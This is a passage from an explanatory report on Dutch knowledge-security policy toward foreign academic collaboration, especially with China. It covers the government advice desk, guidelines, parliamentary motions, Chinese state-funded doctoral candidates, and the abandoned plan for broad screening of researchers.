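The desk does not advise on appointing individual researchers or admitting individual students, and does not accept CVs, because it has no legal basis for processing personal data. RVO's *Inventarisatie expertise- en adviesloket kennisveiligheid* (2021), a survey of what institutions needed from a desk, had listed the admission of foreign doctoral candidates and researchers among the five subjects on which they most wanted the government's help. In January 2022 the cabinet still gave the admission of foreign doctoral candidates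 as an example of a question for the desk. By April 2026 a bill to remove the restriction was in public consultation.

Institutions submitted 148 questions between the opening and 21 December 2022. The Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap published this partial breakdown, in which the categories by subject and by country overlap:

| Questions to the desk in 2022 | Number |
|---|---|
| Whether to work with a foreign institution or company | 40 |
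| Working with a researcher from a particular foreign institution | 39 |
| Partners from China | 52 |
| Partners from Russia | 21 |
| Partners from Iran | 16 |

Coordinators often already had doubts and wanted more information before deciding. Many asked about dual-use technology and sanctions because they found it hard to tell whether a field was sensitive or which sanctions applied. The evaluators later had data on 594 requests.

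De Boer and colleagues concluded that the desk had raised awareness and helped institutions learn to assess risks, especially in its first years. As institutions gained experience, the advice became less useful to them. Many now found it slow, generic and no better than their own analysis, and some had stopped asking for it. Others mostly used it to check or justify a decision. The evaluators told the ministry to choose between building the desk into a stronger centre of expertise and reducing it to an information point. Its budget had been about 1.8 million euros a year since 2023.

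The evaluators' evidence is better on what users thought than on what the advice prevented. They interviewed 15 institutions and read 20 anonymised cases, which the desk had selected in consultation with them. The files did not show whether an institution had followed the advice, and the evaluators could not find out because the cases were anonymised.

### An illustration: a drone project

The following case is invented. A group at a Dutch technical university develops software that lets drones navigate by camera when they lose their satellite signal. A Chinese university with military links proposes a four-year joint project and gives crop inspection as the purpose. It offers to pay for two doctoral candidates, who will come to the Netherlands.

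The group first has to recognise that its field is sensitive. Navigation is a category of dual-use technology, but the group leader regards the project as basic research on image analysis. This may be right at the start, but by the third year the group could have a working prototype, and export control may apply at that stage. If the university never listed the field as sensitive, the project may go ahead without anyone outside the group looking at it.

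Suppose the group does notice. The country rankings give it reason to be careful with China, but contain no information about this partner. The Australian database of Chinese universities shows the military links, but may not show whether this department works for the army. The group will struggle to find out if it has nobody who reads Chinese. The check would be harder still if the offer came through a civilian company.

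The coordinator then asks the desk. The intelligence services may have information that isn't in the database, but they may also have nothing on this department. De Boer and colleagues recommended that the desk tell the university when it cannot add specific intelligence. Otherwise, the university could take the lack of information as a sign that there is no danger.

The desk cannot assess the two doctoral candidates. The university can ask for a Dutch certificate of good conduct, but it is based only on Dutch records, so it reveals very little about someone who has just arrived. If the field falls under the sanctions rules for North Korea and Iran, the government checks every candidate. Otherwise, the university has to rely on their CVs, its own interviews and the ordinary visa procedure.

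The desk advises against the project. The board may still approve it, perhaps because it values the research and thinks a strict contract will be enough. The contract limits the project to agriculture, and in it the partner promises civilian use. If the university finds out that the partner has broken that promise, it can end the collaboration, but it cannot take back what the partner has learned.

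Export control could still stop part of the project. If the software is on the European list, the university needs a licence to send it to China, and the government assesses the risk of each application. This safeguard works only if the university applies, and by 2019 universities had hardly ever done so.

After four years the agreement comes up for renewal. The group now depends on the Chinese money, so it has a reason to describe the project favourably to the board. But the board needs the group's expertise to judge how close the software has come to military use.

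### Why the guidelines barely mention China

The cabinet gave several reasons for a country-neutral approach. Threats came from more than one state, so it wanted rules that could apply to any of them. It also feared that if the Netherlands alone took strong measures against certain countries, those countries would retaliate against Dutch companies and research.

Two further reasons were legal. MPs had asked the cabinet to add China to the special supervision for North Korea and Iran. The cabinet answered that this supervision depended on international sanctions, and that no relevant United Nations or European sanctions applied to China. It also cited a 2012 Dutch Supreme Court ruling confirming that such checks may not distinguish by nationality.

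The guidelines also said that a policy aimed at a few "high-risk" countries could overlook threats from elsewhere and cast suspicion on everything connected with those countries, which would be bad for science and contrary to the principle of non-discrimination. The 2026 edition keeps the approach and warns staff against viewing all students and researchers from countries such as China or Iran with suspicion, Ad Valvas reported.

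As a result, the guide's only major reference to China is to the Australian database, as Erasmus Magazine noted at the launch. North Korea and Iran have their own section because of the sanctions. Researchers can learn from the guidelines that a partner's military ties matter, but not how Chinese universities relate to the army or the Communist Party, or how Chinese funding programmes work. Many of the centre's interviewees had said they lacked this kind of knowledge.

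The legal reasons do not answer this objection, because they concern checks on people and a chapter on the Chinese university system would not have required any. The government had itself asked for the HCSS checklist on China. The fear of retaliation is more relevant, since Beijing might have taken offence at an official guide that named China. But the cabinet feared that strong measures would provoke retaliation, and providing background information is a mild measure.

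The legal position on nationality also shifted. In January 2022 the cabinet was considering screening that would apply only to people from outside the European Union. In a debate during the 2024–2025 session of the Tweede Kamer, an MP cited a letter in which the minister ruled out such a distinction because of the ban on discrimination.

The desk makes up for part of what the guidelines omit, because it can call on country experts at the foreign ministry and RVO. More than a third of the questions in its first year were about China. But the desk helps only those who know enough to ask. According to the evaluation, experienced institutions wanted less general information about countries by 2026 and more knowledge of specific technologies and threats, which complicates the case for more country expertise. A chapter on China would probably have been most useful to beginners in 2022.

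### How the measures compare with the centre's advice

Several of the measures resemble what the centre had recommended between 2019 and 2021, though often without the part about China.

| The centre's advice | The measures of 2020–2022 |
|---|---|
| A China support desk that also helps institutions find promising partners, fields and funding | A desk for all countries, used mainly to assess risks |
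| Guidelines that assign responsibilities, with a supplement on China | Guidelines that make boards responsible, without a supplement |
| A government that speaks with a single voice | One answer from all ministries and services through the desk |
| Seminars, good practices and a more regular dialogue | Talks with boards, and a network for coordinators |
| "Green lists" of areas for safe collaboration | None in the guidelines |
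| "Red lines" set by the government | No new prohibitions in the guidelines, but binding checks in preparation |

The desk is the closest match. RVO runs it, and RVO's service for businesses was the centre's model. RVO invites questions about opportunities from any country, but the questions published for 2022 were mostly about whether a partnership was safe. A coordinator can ask which Chinese laboratory leads a harmless field, but the back office consists largely of departments and services that deal with threats, export rules and sanctions.

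According to de Boer and colleagues, the government based the desk's design largely on RVO's survey of institutions, and chose RVO to run the desk because the agency knew the sector, was easy to approach and had set up such desks before. Officials could also have read the centre's proposal, but the documents do not credit it. Institutions were asking for advice themselves, and a single desk is an obvious way to provide it.

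The English text of the guidelines does not mention the centre. The centre is also missing from the source list of the Dutch original, the *Nationale leidraad kennisveiligheid* (2022). That list consists mainly of government documents, codes of conduct and foreign guidelines, and omits even the HCSS checklist. It does include the cabinet's letter of November 2020, which mentions the centre twice in passing.

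Another indirect trace is a footnote in the launch letter from the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap. The ministry noted there that the wish for clear rules and an advice desk had also come up at the parliamentary round table of October 2021, for which d'Hooghe had written her paper. It named none of the participants, and RVO had finished the survey used to design the desk three months before the round table.

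## How Parliament pressed for stricter rules, and why broad screening was dropped

On 4 April 2022, two months after the guidelines were published, education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf wrote to the knowledge institutions to urge them to put the guidelines into practice. He asked every board to make a risk analysis or update an old one, finish it shortly after the summer and report the results to its supervisory board. He also asked boards to review existing agreements and, where possible, end those that carried serious risks for national security. Dijkgraaf set out these demands to the Tweede Kamer on 19 May.

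New reporting overtook the letter almost at once. That day and the next, Follow the Money and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published the Dutch results of an investigation by journalists from seven European countries. The journalists found 93 Chinese military scientists who had gathered knowledge at Dutch institutions over ten years, in fields such as hypersonic aircraft and reinforced concrete.

### The VVD asks for a ban

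Four MPs attended the debate on 2 June, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022). Ruben Brekelmans of the VVD said that the collaboration had taken place in full view of a university's board and so was not covert espionage. He argued that universities either could not judge which ties were unwise or put other interests above security. He wanted to ban collaboration in military and dual-use technology with organisations and people from countries that threatened Dutch security, and to oblige universities to report risky ties to the advice desk.

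Van der Laan of D66, a progressive liberal party, felt torn between academic freedom and security. In February she had asked for a "green list" for collaboration with China, but that went too far at the time. D'Hooghe had suggested the same idea to MPs in October 2021, but Van der Laan did not say where she got it.

Dijkgraaf did not want a ban on whole fields. He explained that the dual-use rules covered exports, and that a visiting researcher who picks up knowledge in a laboratory does not apply for an export licence. He offered binding agreements with universities, an external audit that would start the same year, and a government check on people from outside the European Union who wanted to enter a sensitive field. He promised to finish the framework for this check by the end of 2022 and to apply it from 2023. Because the check could end in a firm refusal, he considered it equivalent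 to a ban.

Brekelmans asked what the minister would do if a university ignored urgent advice from the desk. Dijkgraaf assumed he would not need a sanction. His answer to the VVD therefore included only one enforceable measure, a screening system that did not exist yet.

On 27 September MPs voted on two motions, which in the Netherlands express the chamber's wishes but do not bind the government. *Motie van de leden Van der Woude en Van der Molen* (2022) asked the minister to make institutions carry out their risk analyses systematically and classify their foreign partnerships by risk. It also asked for auditors to examine the results of the analyses as well as the procedure. Van der Woude, of the VVD, had heard of an institution that thought the exercise was nonsense and was interviewing all its scientists, whatever their field. Every party except the small left-wing BIJ1 supported the motion.

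The other motion came from Dekker of Forum for Democracy (FVD), a far-right party, who wanted the government to keep Chinese students and researchers out of all sensitive fields. Dijkgraaf advised against it. In the debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Kennisveiligheid Nederlandse kennisinstellingen*, he said that collaboration with China was still useful in some areas and that the rules had to keep working if geopolitics changed. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Kennisveiligheid Nederlandse kennisinstellingen* (2022) records that only five groups voted for the motion. The VVD voted against, although its own proposal in June would also have depended partly on where people came from.

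### What reviewers found

A year after the AWTI had called for a learning approach, the research firms Dialogic and Oberon reviewed how universities were applying the guidelines. Dijkgraaf told the Tweede Kamer that all universities had made the risk analysis he had asked for. He saw reason to intensify the policy but not to change it, and thought the review confirmed the value of the AWTI's approach.

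The reviewers had also found a basic problem with how universities recorded their partnerships. According to *Motie van de leden Rooderkerk en Paternotte* (2024), Oberon, Dialogic and the AWTI all advised including a single definition of international collaboration in the next edition of the guidelines. Without one, two universities could both submit complete lists but count different things. Rooderkerk and Paternotte, both D66 MPs, asked for every university to have a central, up-to-date overview of its partnerships by the end of 2024. RVO had already warned in 2020 that boards could lack this overview, so this part of self-regulation had moved slowly.

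Dialogic and Oberon examined the universities of applied sciences in 2024. In December 2025, Sense Hofstede's *The Netherlands*, a country briefing for a European database of academic ties with China, still described these institutions as a weak spot. Hofstede, a China specialist who used to work at Leiden University and Clingendael, wanted to involve them more in policymaking, especially where they share a campus with a technical university.

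Hofstede used open sources and documents that Follow the Money had obtained through freedom of information requests. He found almost 500 ties between Dutch and Chinese institutions. About 40 per cent involved universities linked to the Chinese army, and half of those, or nearly 100, carried a "high" or "very high" risk. Delft had current or past ties with four of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of Chinese universities that work closely with the army. Huawei worked with seven Dutch universities. Agriculture was the most common priority area, and Hofstede saw only limited sharing in other sensitive areas.

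These figures are less alarming and less complete than they look. The risk ratings come from ASPI's database and apply to the Chinese university as a whole, so a harmless project with a risky partner counts as a risky tie. Universities had not disclosed everything, and the subjects of Delft's work with Huawei were blacked out in the documents. The total also can't be used to measure growth since RVO's survey, which was much narrower.

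Hofstede thought the Dutch approach was in many ways a European success, and he gave journalists and Parliament part of the credit for how much was known. But he thought voluntary cooperation was reaching its limits, because a non-binding system depends on the goodwill of academics, and many he had spoken to were already unhappy with the existing measures. Universities were also not the only ones to misjudge a project. In one of his examples, the Dutch defence ministry had supplied NATO bullets for the research on armoured concrete in Eindhoven that later caused a scandal.

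### The doctoral candidates on Chinese grants

Doctoral candidates funded by the CSC, the Chinese state scholarship body, put particular strain on self-regulation. After questions from MPs, the education ministry commissioned a study through the China Knowledge Network. *Dutch collaboration with PhD students sponsored by the China Scholarship Council* (d'Hooghe and Martin, 2024) reports that there were about 2,197 of these candidates at Dutch universities and national research institutes in 2023. Some 1,145 worked in engineering, technology and the natural sciences, and 602 at medical faculties. Only three countries hosted more students and researchers on CSC grants.

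Six universities had contracts with the CSC, and d'Hooghe and Martin found no political conditions in those contracts. The conditions that worried MPs were in the contracts that students signed and in guidelines on the CSC's website, so a university could miss them even if it read its own agreement carefully. Students had to support the leadership of the Communist Party, report regularly to the Chinese embassy or consulate and obey its instructions.

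The institutions were mainly concerned about self-censorship, pressure from the Chinese authorities and a lack of openness on the Chinese side. They were less worried about unwanted technology transfer, because most of these candidates did research that was far from practical use. That judgement deserves some caution, because the universities usually chose who would speak to the researchers, and they benefited from candidates whose living costs someone else paid. Dijkgraaf had also told MPs in 2022 that knowledge might need protection before it became a usable technology.

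D'Hooghe and Martin did not recommend a ban. They advised the government to:

- give institutions guidance on working with the CSC, including the areas in which to avoid it;
- help universities negotiate with the CSC together, and explore a joint European effort;
- publish translations of the CSC's rules;
- help institutions find other sources of funding, and encourage them to plan for a sudden end to collaboration with China.

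In eleven faculties or departments, CSC students made up more than 15 per cent of all doctoral candidates, though universities as a whole did not depend on the CSC.

Parliament went further on 21 May 2024, when Martens-America, Brekelmans and Hertzberger (2024), in *Motie van het lid Martens-America c.s*, asked the government to consult institutions so that they would admit no new CSC candidates to sensitive fields. The three MPs, two from the VVD and one from the centrist New Social Contract (NSC), put the number of candidates at about 2,000. They listed the contract terms and added that every student needed a sponsor who could not leave China for long. They argued that these conditions created a "very large and real risk" that China would pressure students into sharing sensitive knowledge.

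The motion does not name the Clingendael report. The motion's figure and contract terms closely match those in the report, but Trouw had already published a similar figure. The MPs considered the obligation to obey the embassy enough reason to keep someone out of a sensitive laboratory, whereas d'Hooghe and Martin wanted institutions to decide where the risk was acceptable.

According to the Tweede Kamer's *Sectorbeeld kennisveiligheid universiteiten*, Dijkgraaf left the decision to the chamber, but with two reservations: institutions must not break the ban on discrimination, and they had to weigh each case separately. The scholarship rule would affect Chinese applicants almost exclusively, even though it did not mention nationality. D'Hooghe and Martin had also heard serious concern at universities about stigmatisation of Chinese students and scholars.

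The chamber adopted the motion a week later, together with four others from the same debate. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Sectorbeeld kennisveiligheid universiteiten* lists the votes by party.

| Motion | Proposed by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **September 2022** | | |
| Systematic risk analyses, with a risk classification of partnerships | VVD, CDA | Adopted, BIJ1 against |
| Keep Chinese students and researchers out of all sensitive fields | FVD | Rejected, with only FVD, PVV, SGP, BBB and the Den Haan group in favour |
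| **May 2024** | | |
| Examine whether the advice desk should also give unsolicited advice | VVD | Adopted unanimously |
| Consult institutions so that no new CSC candidates enter sensitive fields | VVD, NSC | Adopted, GroenLinks-PvdA and Volt against |
| Advise against sharing intellectual property in sensitive fields with countries where the state in practice ends up owning it | NSC, VVD, D66 | Adopted unanimously |
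| Take the concerns of universities and the Royal Academy into account in the screening bill | GroenLinks-PvdA | Adopted, PVV, FVD and JA21 against |
| A central overview of partnerships at each university, and uniform risk criteria | D66 | Adopted, PVV, BBB, FVD and JA21 against |

The Clingendael report seems to have affected universities too. Hofstede wrote that most of their agreements with the CSC had since ended or were under review, and he linked this to the report.

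### The centre in these debates

D'Hooghe was the only one of the centre's authors to play a visible part in the CSC dispute, and she did so as a senior research fellow at Clingendael. The report describes her without mentioning Leiden. No speaker in the debates of June 2022, September 2022 and May 2024 mentioned the Leiden Asia Centre, and it does not appear in any of the seven motions.

When Van der Laan asked about the Confucius Institutes, Dijkgraaf did cite d'Hooghe's earlier Clingendael study. He said that after the study his predecessor had advised the institutions involved to end the cooperation, and that he understood both had now separated from the Confucius Institutes. Hofstede, however, described two Confucius Institutes as still operating in 2025, in Groningen and Maastricht, hosted by Dutch institutions.

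The other possible link is the AWTI, the centre's former client. Rooderkerk and Paternotte cited the council in 2024 for its advice on a common definition, but did not credit the centre with that advice.

### From a framework to a bill

Dijkgraaf did not introduce the screening he had promised for 2023. In May 2024 he told MPs that he would also miss his target of opening a public consultation before the summer. He needed to define the sensitive technologies more precisely and was studying advice from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights on whom to screen. Justis, the government agency that might carry out the checks, had also asked for more time.

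His successor, Eppo Bruins, the former chair of the AWTI, wrote to the Tweede Kamer in January 2025 about whom the bill would cover and published a draft in April. Researchers, students and technical support staff would all need a check before gaining access to sensitive technology at a knowledge institution, according to *Wet screening kennisveiligheid* on the government's consultation site, internetconsultatie.nl.

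DutchNews.nl's *The Netherlands to screen academics to stop knowledge leaks* (2025) reported that the ministry expected to screen about 8,000 people a year, including Dutch nationals. The sensitive fields included rocket science, artificial intelligence, quantum technology, biotechnology and microchips. Screeners would look at a person's police record, education, work, family background and contacts with certain regimes, and could use information from the intelligence services.

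Some MPs objected to screening everyone rather than only people from risky countries. Bruins replied that a broad check would prevent discrimination. He added that foreign intelligence services also pressured academics who were not their citizens. He admitted that the system could fail, because a foreign service might recruit someone years after the check.

The case for the bill was that the state, unlike universities, had access to intelligence, could apply one standard to every institution, and could refuse a person outright. The government told the Tweede Kamer (2025) that screening was the final part of its knowledge security policy, in addition to the existing measures.

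Universities warned that talented academics would choose other countries. The Royal Academy and the universities had already raised concerns about privacy, stigmatisation, academic freedom and money in 2024. A response from business, published on internetconsultatie.nl, predicted that screening across a broad list of technologies would harm Dutch competitiveness. In June 2025, the government's advisory board on regulatory burden judged the proposal insufficiently substantiated, according to a later letter from the minister republished on 1848.nl.

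### Why the broad version failed

On 11 June 2026 education minister Rianne Letschert, of D66, told Parliament that the plan was not feasible. *Plan to screen students working with "sensitive tech" scrapped* (Pascoe, 2026) reports that experts had concluded it would not meet "the criteria of effectiveness, feasibility and proportionality". The system could not screen 8,000 people a year and would cost more than expected. Students and researchers would face long waits before starting.

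Letschert feared they would go elsewhere in the meantime. She also thought the proposal lacked focus and would have covered more people than necessary, as NL Times' *Minister scraps proposal for extensive screening of foreign researchers* (2026) reported. She still saw value in screening where it was really needed, and said "doing nothing is not an option". She set aside an extra 80 million euros over five years to help universities protect themselves.

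Much of the problem stemmed from the question of nationality. Extending the check from non-EU citizens to everyone made the plan easier to defend in court, but added many people, including Dutch students, whom nobody particularly suspected. The larger group meant higher costs and longer queues, and made the plan harder to justify as proportionate.

Both sides can cite the universities' own checks. Pascoe wrote that research by the broadcaster NOS showed that hundreds of placements a year did not go ahead because institutions considered them too risky. Opponents of the bill could take this as proof that self-regulation works, though the figure does not show how many risky candidates got through or how many harmless ones institutions turned away.

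### The narrower plan

Letschert reported on 30 October 2026 that she is studying whether a "narrow" screening would be a feasible alternative, in a letter available as 1848.nl's *Stand van zaken haalbaarheidsanalyse screening kennisveiligheid* (2026). It would cover fewer technologies, and she is considering checking only researchers, not master's students, according to Vox magazine's *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026). Both changes would reduce the number of people screened without distinguishing by nationality.

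She could not yet say which fields would stay on the list. Artificial intelligence was on the 2025 list, and she has neither confirmed nor removed it. The choice would be difficult because AI is used in so many disciplines that including all of it could make the screening broad again.

Letschert also wants to coordinate the rules with those for companies, which hold sensitive knowledge too, so that universities do not face stricter ones. The association of universities, UNL, stressed that some institutions run much less risk than others and that security is expensive. It preferred that universities keep the responsibility, but asked for more clarity on dual-use research. The Royal Academy and the research funder NWO welcomed the narrower approach but still warned of discrimination and harm to academic freedom.

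Another option is to oblige institutions to run their own access policy instead of having the government screen people. A report by the research organisation RAND Europe, which Letschert sent to Parliament on 19 November, makes this look less promising. The report compared checks on identity and document fraud in the Netherlands, Australia, Germany and Sweden, according to 1848.nl's *Rapport Identiteits- en documentfraude in de context van kennisveiligheid* (2026).

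According to Vox magazine's *Kennisveiligheid* (2026), RAND's researchers concluded that the government could not leave vetting entirely to institutions. Applicants can easily leave a military university or research project off their CV, and some forge diplomas. Such fraud is especially hard to detect when a foreign state helps. RAND recommended that institutions and government share more information, check people at several points instead of once, and work with other European countries.

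This strengthens the argument for a government role, but not necessarily for the 2025 bill. A state screener may also miss a military project that an applicant conceals, unless the intelligence services know about it. A single check on arrival would miss anyone a foreign service recruits later, as Bruins had conceded.

Letschert hopes to report on the narrow version in spring 2027. Meanwhile, universities are making different choices. Eindhoven and Maastricht have cut ties with the Seven Sons, while others see the risks but do not want a ban for now. At Radboud University in Nijmegen, an advisory committee recommended suspending institutional ties with thirteen Chinese partners and keeping CSC students off campus. The board expects to decide in 2027.

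Leiden University wants to expand by bringing in mathematics students from Xi'an Jiaotong University for a year of their bachelor's degree, despite worries among its own staff about the Chinese university's alleged ties to the army. The first 200 could arrive in 2029. Even if a screening law is in force by then, it may not apply to students.
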